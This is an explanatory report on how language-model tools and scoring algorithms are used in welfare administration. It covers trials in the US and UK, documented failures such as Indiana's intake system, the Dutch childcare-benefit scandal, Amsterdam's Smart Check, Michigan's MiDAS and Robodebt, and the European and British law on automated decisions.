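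The caseworkers in the trial advise people and cannot refuse their applications, but their mistakes can be more final than an agency's. A client wrongly told that he doesn't qualify may never apply, and then he has no refusal to appeal. Inside an agency, staff who ask the chatbot instead of opening the manual will in effect apply the chatbot's version of the rules.

Nava also piloted its chatbot in real work with 61 caseworkers over 14 weeks. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, found that about 65 percent of those with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. The project's headline claim of a 40 percent improvement in accuracy comes from the trial with prepared suggestions, not this pilot. The figure seems to be relative, since accuracy in that trial rose by an average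 of 21 percentage points from 49 percent.

### Writing up interviews from recordings

A transcription tool turns the recording of a visit into text, and a language model then rewrites it as the kind of note or report the agency uses. Either step can introduce errors. Joan might say, "I manage in the shower if my neighbor's in the house." If the draft says only that she manages in the shower, and the assessor later uses it to fill in a scored form, she could receive a lower level of care.

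The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers about these tools. The research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an English organization that advises on social care. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all of the social workers described meaningful benefits. They had less paperwork, and some thought their relationships with clients had improved. That is plausible, because an assessor who isn't typing can watch how Joan gets out of her chair.

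Interviews can't show how many minutes the tools saved or how many notes were wrong. The councils' own evaluations do not fill this gap, because they put efficiency ahead of the effects on people who receive care, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026). It also reports that social workers disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the institute also warned of "hallucinations", statements that a model makes up.

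Checking a draft also takes time, and it gets harder as the assessor's memory of the visit fades. As a simple safeguard, the assessor could read the note back to Joan before leaving, since she is the only other person who knows what she said.

Practitioners seem to welcome help with writing more readily than help with thinking. For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with 51 practitioners from two agencies in a Southeast Asian country. In late 2023, 27 of them helped design a tool that turned rough notes into standard reports, listed a client's risks and strengths, and suggested plans. In May 2024, the other 24 tried it on anonymized files from their own cases. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

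Some workers said they could copy and paste the tool's reports, and others were happy to correct them, for example when the tool misinterpreted a client's nickname. Newer workers also liked the suggested plans. One who had no formal training in cognitive behavioral therapy said the tool gave her some idea of where to start. Senior staff worried that juniors would stop thinking critically and fail to notice poor suggestions. Both reactions make sense, because the workers who gain most from suggested plans are also the least able to judge them. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but that will not help these workers find the ones that remain. The study recorded opinions and did not measure time or quality.

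### Drafting questions in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test that Stanford researchers ran with Colorado's labor department. When someone leaves a job and claims unemployment insurance, an adjudicator decides whether they qualify. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. The researchers watched adjudicators at work and found that many kept personal lists of questions, which they pasted into each case and edited by hand.

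The tool they designed with the staff uses two models. The first suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and adds instructions, and the second model drafts the questions. The adjudicator can then edit, delete or add questions, and still decides the claim. Both models were versions of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The agency did not allow claims data to leave its own secure system, which ruled out the larger commercial models. The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on the work of adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

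Eight adjudicators then worked on old claims from people who had quit their jobs, with the tool one week and without it the next, and produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing which drafts the adjudicators had written with the tool.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complex ones, editing took up the time saved. When adjudicators sent questions, they asked slightly more with the tool (4.3 instead of 3.8). The reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without it.

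All eight adjudicators still called it useful, and half believed that it saved them time. An agency that had relied on a staff survey would probably have adopted it.

A comparison with past work would have been just as misleading. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had sent in 54 percent of 90 comparisons, and preferred the old questions in 31 percent. But they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without help to the old ones, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been unusually good, had more time, or taken more care because someone was watching. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model would probably help when an agency is overloaded and has many new staff. It might, but the trial did not include new staff or an overloaded agency.

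The adjudicators sent 22 percent of the drafts unchanged, discarded nearly all the text in about 1 percent and edited the rest. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the model's originals. This is some evidence against automation bias, at least among experienced people who knew they were in a trial.

Authority could shift to the software through the choice of topics. If a woman mentions in passing that she quit over unsafe staffing and nobody asks about it, the facts that would qualify her may never reach the file. The first model can make this less likely by including the topic or more likely by omitting it. Four of the eight adjudicators said it often or sometimes found topics they might have missed. The two who said "often" asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Their unassisted drafts had been weaker than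 their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced adjudicators most, but they grouped people by survey answers, not experience, and a finding about two people needs to be replicated.

No claimant received these questions, so the trial can't show whether they would have led to more correct decisions. The food-assistance trial can't show this for its suggestions either, because it scored caseworkers' answers and did not track which clients got food. Answers were much more accurate with suggestions, but the trial found no more time saved than in Colorado. A typical answer took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. Magesh and colleagues noticed that companies selling such tools to agencies talked almost entirely about speed.

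### Does any agency let a language model refuse people?

No public body is known to let a language model refuse an application for support. This is fairly certain for the systems described here. Colorado's adjudicators make every decision themselves, and the DWP states that its letter scanner neither makes nor influences decisions about entitlement. *Social Security Benefits* (Western, 2026) records that a DWP minister told Parliament in April 2026 that the department did not use generative AI, the kind that writes text, to help people directly with their claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) quotes the department's promise that staff will always decide the cases that a newer machine-learning program selects for review.

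These are the department's own statements, and they cover one country. For the rest of the world, the claim rests mainly on a lack of reports to the contrary. That is weak evidence, because a town can automate its refusals without much publicity and a caseworker can paste a case into a public chatbot without telling her manager.

People can also lose support without being refused it. The DWP has sought a supplier for a system that would talk to callers, work out what they want and pass them to the right person or steer them toward self-service. TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* put the cost at up to £23.4 million, with a planned start in July 2026. A caller sent to a web page that she can't use may give up.

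When a person makes the decision, it matters a lot whether she knows how the software goes wrong. In a letter deposited in Parliament in 2024, the DWP wrote that AI does not replace human judgment and that its staff were therefore not trained to assess AI decisions. But relying on human judgment is a reason to train staff, because those who are supposed to catch a program's mistakes need that training most. An agency could also require officials to open the original documents before they refuse anyone, and record whether they did. If most refusals followed two minutes with a summary, the agency would know that its officials were mostly approving what the model had written.

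## Which failures are documented, and where in the process did they arise?

In the best-documented failures, the fault often arose before an official saw the file, when the agency collected documents, chose whom to investigate or calculated the award. Court rulings, audits and journalists' investigations make it possible to trace where these faults arose.

### Intake: Indiana's task queues

In 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract, worth about $1.3 billion, to overhaul how it handled applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. The work included call centers, an online portal and a paperless document system, according to iTnews' *IBM facing $159m bill over botched govt project*. Applicants had previously dealt with a local caseworker. In the counties that switched, they telephoned or went online, and several workers shared each case. eWeek reported that the new system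 eliminated face-to-face meetings and organized the work by task instead of by case.

The software stored documents and routed tasks but did not score anyone. This might have been harmless if the state had not also been so strict about paperwork. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* describes a zero-tolerance policy for errors, a demand that people resubmit all their eligibility documents, and long waits at the call centers. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued the state, applicants had to send as many as 20 to 30 documents, and the state refused them if even one was missing. In the refusal letter, the state accused them of failing to cooperate. The letter did not specify which document was missing, according to the Indiana Court of Appeals' (2010) summary of the complaint.

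A rule like this turns a small error rate into a large one. Suppose an applicant sends 25 documents, and each has a 1 percent chance of getting lost or ending up in the wrong file. The chance that at least one goes astray is

1 − 0.99²⁵

or about 22 percent. A caseworker who knew the applicant could have telephoned and asked for the bank statement again. A worker who met the file only as a task in a queue had less reason to do so, and the applicant had nobody in particular to call.

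IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* put the reported share of claims the system mishandled at 18.2 percent, up from 4.38 percent before the contract. The best evidence about who lost out comes from *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023), which used records on nearly 3 million recipients. Only about two thirds of Indiana's counties switched to the new system, which made the contract a natural experiment. One year after a county switched, enrollment had fallen by 15 percent in food stamps, 24 percent in cash assistance and 4 percent in Medicaid. The programs differed mainly in how burdensome it was for recipients to prove periodically that they were still eligible.

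These figures are not a count of wrongful refusals, because some of the people who left may no longer have qualified. Wu and Meyer found that the system screened out less needy people when they applied but needier people when they had to renew, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden. Much of the fall in Medicaid enrollment lasted even after Indiana had abandoned the system and restored the old service.

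The governor, Mitch Daniels, ended the contract in October 2009 and announced a "hybrid" system with more face-to-face contact and local teams. In 2012, the Indiana Supreme Court ruled in the ACLU's class action, *Perdue v. Gargano*, that the refusal letters did not explain enough, although the state could still refuse food stamps to an applicant who failed to cooperate. The court also held that Sheila Perdue, a disabled applicant, was entitled to reasonable accommodations, but that these did not necessarily have to include a caseworker. The state had modified the system by the time of the ruling, but the ACLU's lawyer said the problem persisted, according to IBJ, a local business newspaper.

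Indiana and IBM also sued each other. The trial judge ordered the state to pay IBM but wrote that "Neither party deserves to win this case," Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012) reported. Four years later, the state's highest court reversed his main finding and held that IBM had materially breached the contract, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2016). The courts awarded damages to compensate the state, not the people it had refused. IBM owed more than $70 million after the courts subtracted the nearly $50 million in fees the state owed it from $128 million in damages, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

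### Selection for scrutiny: the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials who received a high-scoring file got no information about why it had scored high. They could look for problems in the application but could not judge whether the suspicion had been reasonable.

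Selection was ruinous because of the rules that applied afterwards. The authority could stop payments during an investigation and reclaim the whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare bill herself. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and parents accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan. The country's highest administrative court for such cases accepted this all-or-nothing approach to reclaiming benefit until October 2019, so officials had little room to be more lenient with parents they believed were honest.

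The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many families came under suspicion in ways that did not involve the model, for example through investigations of childcare agencies, so this figure is not a count of the model's mistakes. The scandal came to light through a lawyer for some of the parents, a 2017 report by the national ombudsman, and several years of work by journalists and two members of parliament. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021.

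Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but it would not have helped much if the authority then applied the same rules to different parents. The authority could still have demanded repayment of a year's benefit over a small gap in the paperwork.

### Selection for scrutiny: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating earlier failures when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. According to an article in the newspaper Trouw hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city cared more about protecting vulnerable residents than about catching as many fraudsters as possible. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and treat groups more fairly than its staff had.

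Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes the model's code and results. The model used 15 facts about each application, excluding gender, nationality and ethnic background. A score above 0.56 sent the file to an investigator. Investigators made their own decision and could clear the applicant, but could also demand bank statements, summon her to a meeting or visit her home, so a mistaken flag did some harm even if she received her money.

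The model was trained on past investigations, some of which may have begun because a caseworker was too quick to suspect a foreigner. The city therefore tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's staff had shown different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

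How unfair the model looked depended on the measure.

| Measure, original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, yet non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were far more likely to be flagged. Both can be true because, by these figures, about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot perform equally well for both on every measure. The difference may come partly from how caseworkers had labeled the old cases, which the city admitted was subjective.

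Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The aim was humane, but the measure does not quite achieve it. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15 percent of each group, it would flag about 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with about 28 percent of the Dutch ones. The non-Dutch rate would be higher because a smaller share of that group has nothing to investigate.

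To correct the bias, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had been worth investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the test data, this nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. It also increased the model's bias against full-time parents, who had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged.

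From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, now with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The city also carried out more investigations than before, but they were barely more likely to find anything. In late November it announced it was shelving the project.

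The model flagged too many applicants because its threshold suited the training data, in which more than half the cases had been worth investigating. The old process had flagged only about 7 percent of real cases, so the city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is less well understood, and with only three months of applications, some of it may have been chance. This is harder to settle because the model replaced the old process completely. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers as before, it could have compared the two processes on similar applicants in the same months.

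Amsterdam still did several things that agencies rarely do. It tested the model on real applications before the results could harm anyone, and it chose a measure of fairness and gave its reasons. In a public register, the City of Amsterdam described the pilot and explained that an employee would check each flag. It also consulted a council of citizens, as Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) records. When journalists asked for the code, the city shared it promptly. It could not legally share data about individuals, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals, though some results did not exactly match its earlier ones. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam also ended its project when the pilot went badly, despite years of work.

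### Selection for scrutiny: Universal Credit advances

People who claim Universal Credit in the UK usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, but they can ask for an advance, which they must pay back, if they can't manage until then. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to choose which advance requests staff should check for fraud before paying, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

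Staff can approve or refuse any request they receive. They do not see the risk score, and the department does not tell them whether the model sent the file. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, according to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, since staff can hardly defer to a score they have not seen, but it cannot protect people from the effects of being selected. The model's referrals delay payment by a median of one day, which is short but matters to someone with no money for food, and some people have to find extra evidence.

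DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), compared how often the model referred people in different groups and how often staff then refused the advance, which it counted as a correct referral. In the table below, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group. The last column is the product of the first two and shows the relative chance of being both referred and refused.

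| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | Referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

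The clearest problem is with people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were correct only slightly more than half as often. People aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but the department rightly advises caution about this estimate because they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

The result for foreigners is harder to judge because it depends on the definition of fairness. The model was fair by one common definition, since a referral was about as likely to be correct for foreigners as for UK nationals. It was unfair by Amsterdam's definition because foreigners were more than twice as likely to face a check that found nothing. The department saw the mismatch between the two columns as a reason to retrain the model.

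It called the results for couples "good" because both figures were below 1. This test is too easy to pass. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, though referrals of couples were right only a quarter as often. If the aim is to check people in proportion to the fraud among them, the model should have referred far fewer couples. All the figures also depend on treating a refusal as proof that the referral was correct, but a worker may refuse an honest person who cannot find the right document in time.

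The department could not test for bias by race, sex or disability, because fewer than 70 percent of the people the model referred had answered the questions about these. It concluded there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, but it did not have the data to know this for most of the characteristics that British equality law protects.

The model's benefits are also modest. The department says it is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection, but most of its referrals could still be wrong. If 7.5 percent of requests were fraudulent, roughly the top of the department's estimate when measured by value, a model 2.9 times as good as chance would be right in about 22 percent of referrals. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to Parliament, puts the direct saving at less than £5 million over three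 years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. The department's estimate of fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but these ranges overlap, and the department does not check a random sample of advances to measure fraud. If fraud did fall, other controls or deterrence must explain most of the change, because the model directly saved at most about £1.7 million a year.

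Outsiders pressed for this information for years. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that it became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested it under freedom-of-information law. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) promised to publish such analyses after a parliamentary committee took up the charity's evidence, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department still withholds the model's design, its data and the number of requests the model refers.

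In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry without further action. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that officials had shown the IMA confidential evidence that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That doesn't rule out the disparity. Smart Check did not use nationality either, but its first version wrongly flagged foreigners more often because other facts it used acted as proxies for nationality.

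The department is now testing a second model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to researchers quoted by IBTimes UK, only 21 percent of these reviews find a payment error. That is a good reason to look for a better way of choosing cases, but it also means that roughly four in five people go through a review that finds no payment error, so it matters whom the new model picks.

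### The formula: Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and older people at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to set the hours, up to 56 a week. The state then introduced a formula that used about 60 facts from a long questionnaire, filled in by the nurse, to put each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. As in Australian aged care, the person who made the visit could no longer change the result. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

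Some of the cuts were mistakes. A supplier had installed a version of the formula that did not properly account for diabetes, and another error affected people with cerebral palsy. According to Lecher, hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Answers on the assessment form could also be misleading. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer for people who had lost hours, described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot. A nurse with discretion would presumably have given the man the hours he needed despite that entry.

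The coding errors emerged during De Liban's lawsuits. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected his clients, citing evidence that people had gone without food and remained in soiled clothes. In May 2018 a trial judge struck down the formula because the state had not properly informed the public before adopting it, so he did not have to decide whether it measured need correctly. Arkansas then replaced the formula with standards for how long each task, such as bathing or dressing, should take.

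In Idaho, a federal judge examined the spreadsheet formula that the state used to turn an assessor's findings into a yearly budget for adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011, some people's budgets fell by 20 or 30 percent. When they asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012 and obtained it. The state had built the formula from past records, after throwing out about two thirds of them because of errors and gaps.

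In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process, which protects people from arbitrary decisions by the state. In the settlement, which covered about 4,000 people, Idaho agreed to develop a new method. A human reviewer inside the agency could have learned most of what the lawyers found by asking how many records the formula was based on, but nobody who had that question seems to have had the power to stop the formula's use.

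Arkansas's supplier coded a formula incorrectly, and a test on a few hundred old files of people with diabetes or cerebral palsy would probably have revealed the error. Idaho's formula, by contrast, would have been unreliable even if the spreadsheet had calculated it perfectly, and finding that out required looking at the data behind it.

### Missing review: Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find that a claimant had committed fraud without anyone reviewing the case. When a claimant's report didn't match her employer's, the program sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used because she had gone back to work. If she didn't reply within ten days, the program could find that she had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the amount she had allegedly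 been overpaid, plus interest, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

Some of the mismatches came from the program's arithmetic, which could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. If a man earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven, this averaging would give him earnings of about $460 every week, including the weeks in which he had truthfully reported earning nothing.

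News reports have given error rates of 93, 85 and 70 percent for MiDAS. The rates differ because they describe different sets of cases. The 93 percent rate comes from the state's first review, published in late 2016, which covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. A fuller review the next year covered all fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Wrong | Number wrong (approx.) |
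|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, about 74 percent of the remaining automatic findings were wrong, which brings the overall error rate down to 85 percent. The figure of about 40,000 victims in many accounts comes from counting findings as people, although some people had more than one finding.

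The second row shows that 44 percent of fraud findings were wrong even when a person had worked on them, which would be a scandal on its own. Staff may have been given harder cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure how many errors they prevented.

Lawyers and a law school clinic noticed the pattern because so many clients told the same story. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, after a federal lawsuit, and it repaid about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled their case for $20 million.

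Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, it spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and billed them for benefits it claimed they had not been entitled to. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million, covering about 470,000 debts, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

### Comparing the cases

Nobody can calculate how often sorting software fails from these cases, which are well known because something went wrong. Software that works does not lead to a lawsuit, and neither does a fault that an agency quietly corrects or that no applicant notices. A visible loss, such as the cut in Tammy Dobbs's hours, is also more likely to become a well-known case than a wrong place on a waiting list.

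The cases show that people with the formal power to correct a fault can still let it through. Dutch officials examined the files by hand, and Michigan's staff took part in thousands of wrong findings. Applicants and their lawyers uncovered most of the faults, usually after a year or more of harm. Amsterdam and the DWP found theirs through their own analyses, but only Amsterdam had decided in advance to pause and review its model before using it permanently.

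| Case | Where the fault entered | What the human could do | How it was detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana welfare | Intake: lost or missing papers counted as refusal to cooperate | Complete the next task, without responsibility for the whole case | Complaints, a class action and the state's own monitoring |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Selection, followed by all-or-nothing repayment rules | Examine the file without knowing why the model had selected it | A parents' lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament |
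| Amsterdam Smart Check | Selection: new bias and too many flags in the pilot | Clear the applicant after an investigation | The city's own tests |
| Universal Credit advances | Selection: more checks on some groups than the results justified | Approve or refuse, without seeing the score | Internal analysis, made public under outside pressure |
| Arkansas home care | Formula: coding errors and fixed hours for each group | Record answers, but not change the hours | Legal aid lawsuits |
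| Idaho disability budgets | Formula: unreliable data | Record findings, but not change the formula | An ACLU lawsuit |
| Michigan MiDAS | Review: fraud findings by computer alone | Nothing in the automatic cases, since nobody saw them | Claimants' lawyers, a law clinic and later state reviews |
| Robodebt | Calculation of old debts from averaged income | Little, as the scheme left people to disprove the debt | Complaints, court cases and a royal commission |

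## Whom does the law treat as the decider, and who answers for a wrong result?

Claimants in Michigan had no official to question, because a program had issued the fraud findings on its own. In most of the other failures, a person handled the case or signed the decision, even if a program had selected the case or set the amount. European law gives people stronger rights against automated decisions than against human ones, so an agency can avoid some duties by showing that a person decided. Courts and legislators have had to work out how much a person must contribute for a decision to count as human.

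### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based "solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree. A refusal of housing benefit clearly meets the third condition. A low place on a waiting list probably does too if it adds months to the wait.

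Such a decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Public bodies will mostly need a law, because someone who needs help washing is hardly free to refuse consent. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. It also held that the prohibition applies even if no one invokes it, which helps applicants who don't know that a program sorted them.

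That judgment is the SCHUFA ruling, which Austria's highest administrative court later relied on. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. If the judges had accepted this, she could not have got a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender would not have had the information.

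The judges decided that computing the score was a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. This conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding about how closely banks followed low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could therefore count as a decision in one agency and as advice in another, depending on how closely staff follow it.

Override rates are the obvious evidence of whether the software or the caseworker made the decision. Polish officers almost never changed a profile, so the profile would probably count as a decision. Swedish caseworkers usually accepted recommendations that people search for work on their own, but rejected more than half of the recommendations for a support program. A court might find that the software decided for the first group and only advised on the second.

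However, the judges did not set a percentage at which advice becomes a decision, and it would be hard to defend one. Caseworkers who agree with a program 95 percent of the time may have read every file and judged for themselves that the program was usually right, or they may never have opened the files. To tell the difference, a court would have to look at how long they spend on each case, what information they see and what happens to them if they disagree.

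### What an applicant can have explained to her

Someone who faces an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian telephone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data the assessment used and how.

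The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant for home care might learn that she would have received one more level if the form had recorded that she needed daily help with washing. She could then check that answer and have it corrected if it was wrong. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because it would not be a concise explanation she could understand.

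An organization that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. Idaho's blanket refusal to disclose its budget formula would probably have failed this test under EU law.

An applicant's right to learn how the program works is strongest where the decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. If a caseworker properly considers the score and then follows it, that right is weaker, though the applicant can still ask for her own data. Ordinary administrative law usually entitles her to reasons for a refusal, but those may be the caseworker's reasons and may leave out how the score influenced the caseworker.

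### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is using a program to evaluate someone's characteristics or behavior. The section does not define "meaningful", but ministers can declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of involvement does or does not count.

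The new law also allows more automation than the old one. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency that automates a significant decision must tell people about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

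Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including data about health. A public body that relies on such data, even in part, will usually need either explicit consent or a law that authorizes the automated decision in the substantial public interest. If Joan applied to a British council for home care, her file would contain health data, so the council could not automate the decision without one of these. A housing department that ranked applicants only by income and time on the waiting list would have more freedom to automate.

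The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as entirely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would pass this test even if the official who could click "reject" never did. A benefits office needs more, because human involvement there has to be meaningful, but it is unclear how much more.

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from a London public-sector innovation body and a law firm, warns public bodies that a symbolic check is not enough and that reviewers must be prompt and competent. The Department for Work and Pensions wrote in 2024 that its staff need no training to assess AI decisions. If it still believes this, it would struggle to show that its reviewers are competent. The guide also notes that even decisions outside the rule on automation will often be subject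 to duties of human review and transparency under other laws.

The regulator, the ICO, published more detailed draft guidance in March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organizations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Until the guidance is settled, two councils with the same software and staffing could disagree about whether they are automating decisions.

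### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

Article 22 covers individual decisions, while the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates the systems that help produce them, even if a human has the final say. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

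The supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The agency must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system, and anyone seriously harmed by a resulting decision can ask what part the system played.

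These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so some applicants may have to wait past December 2027.

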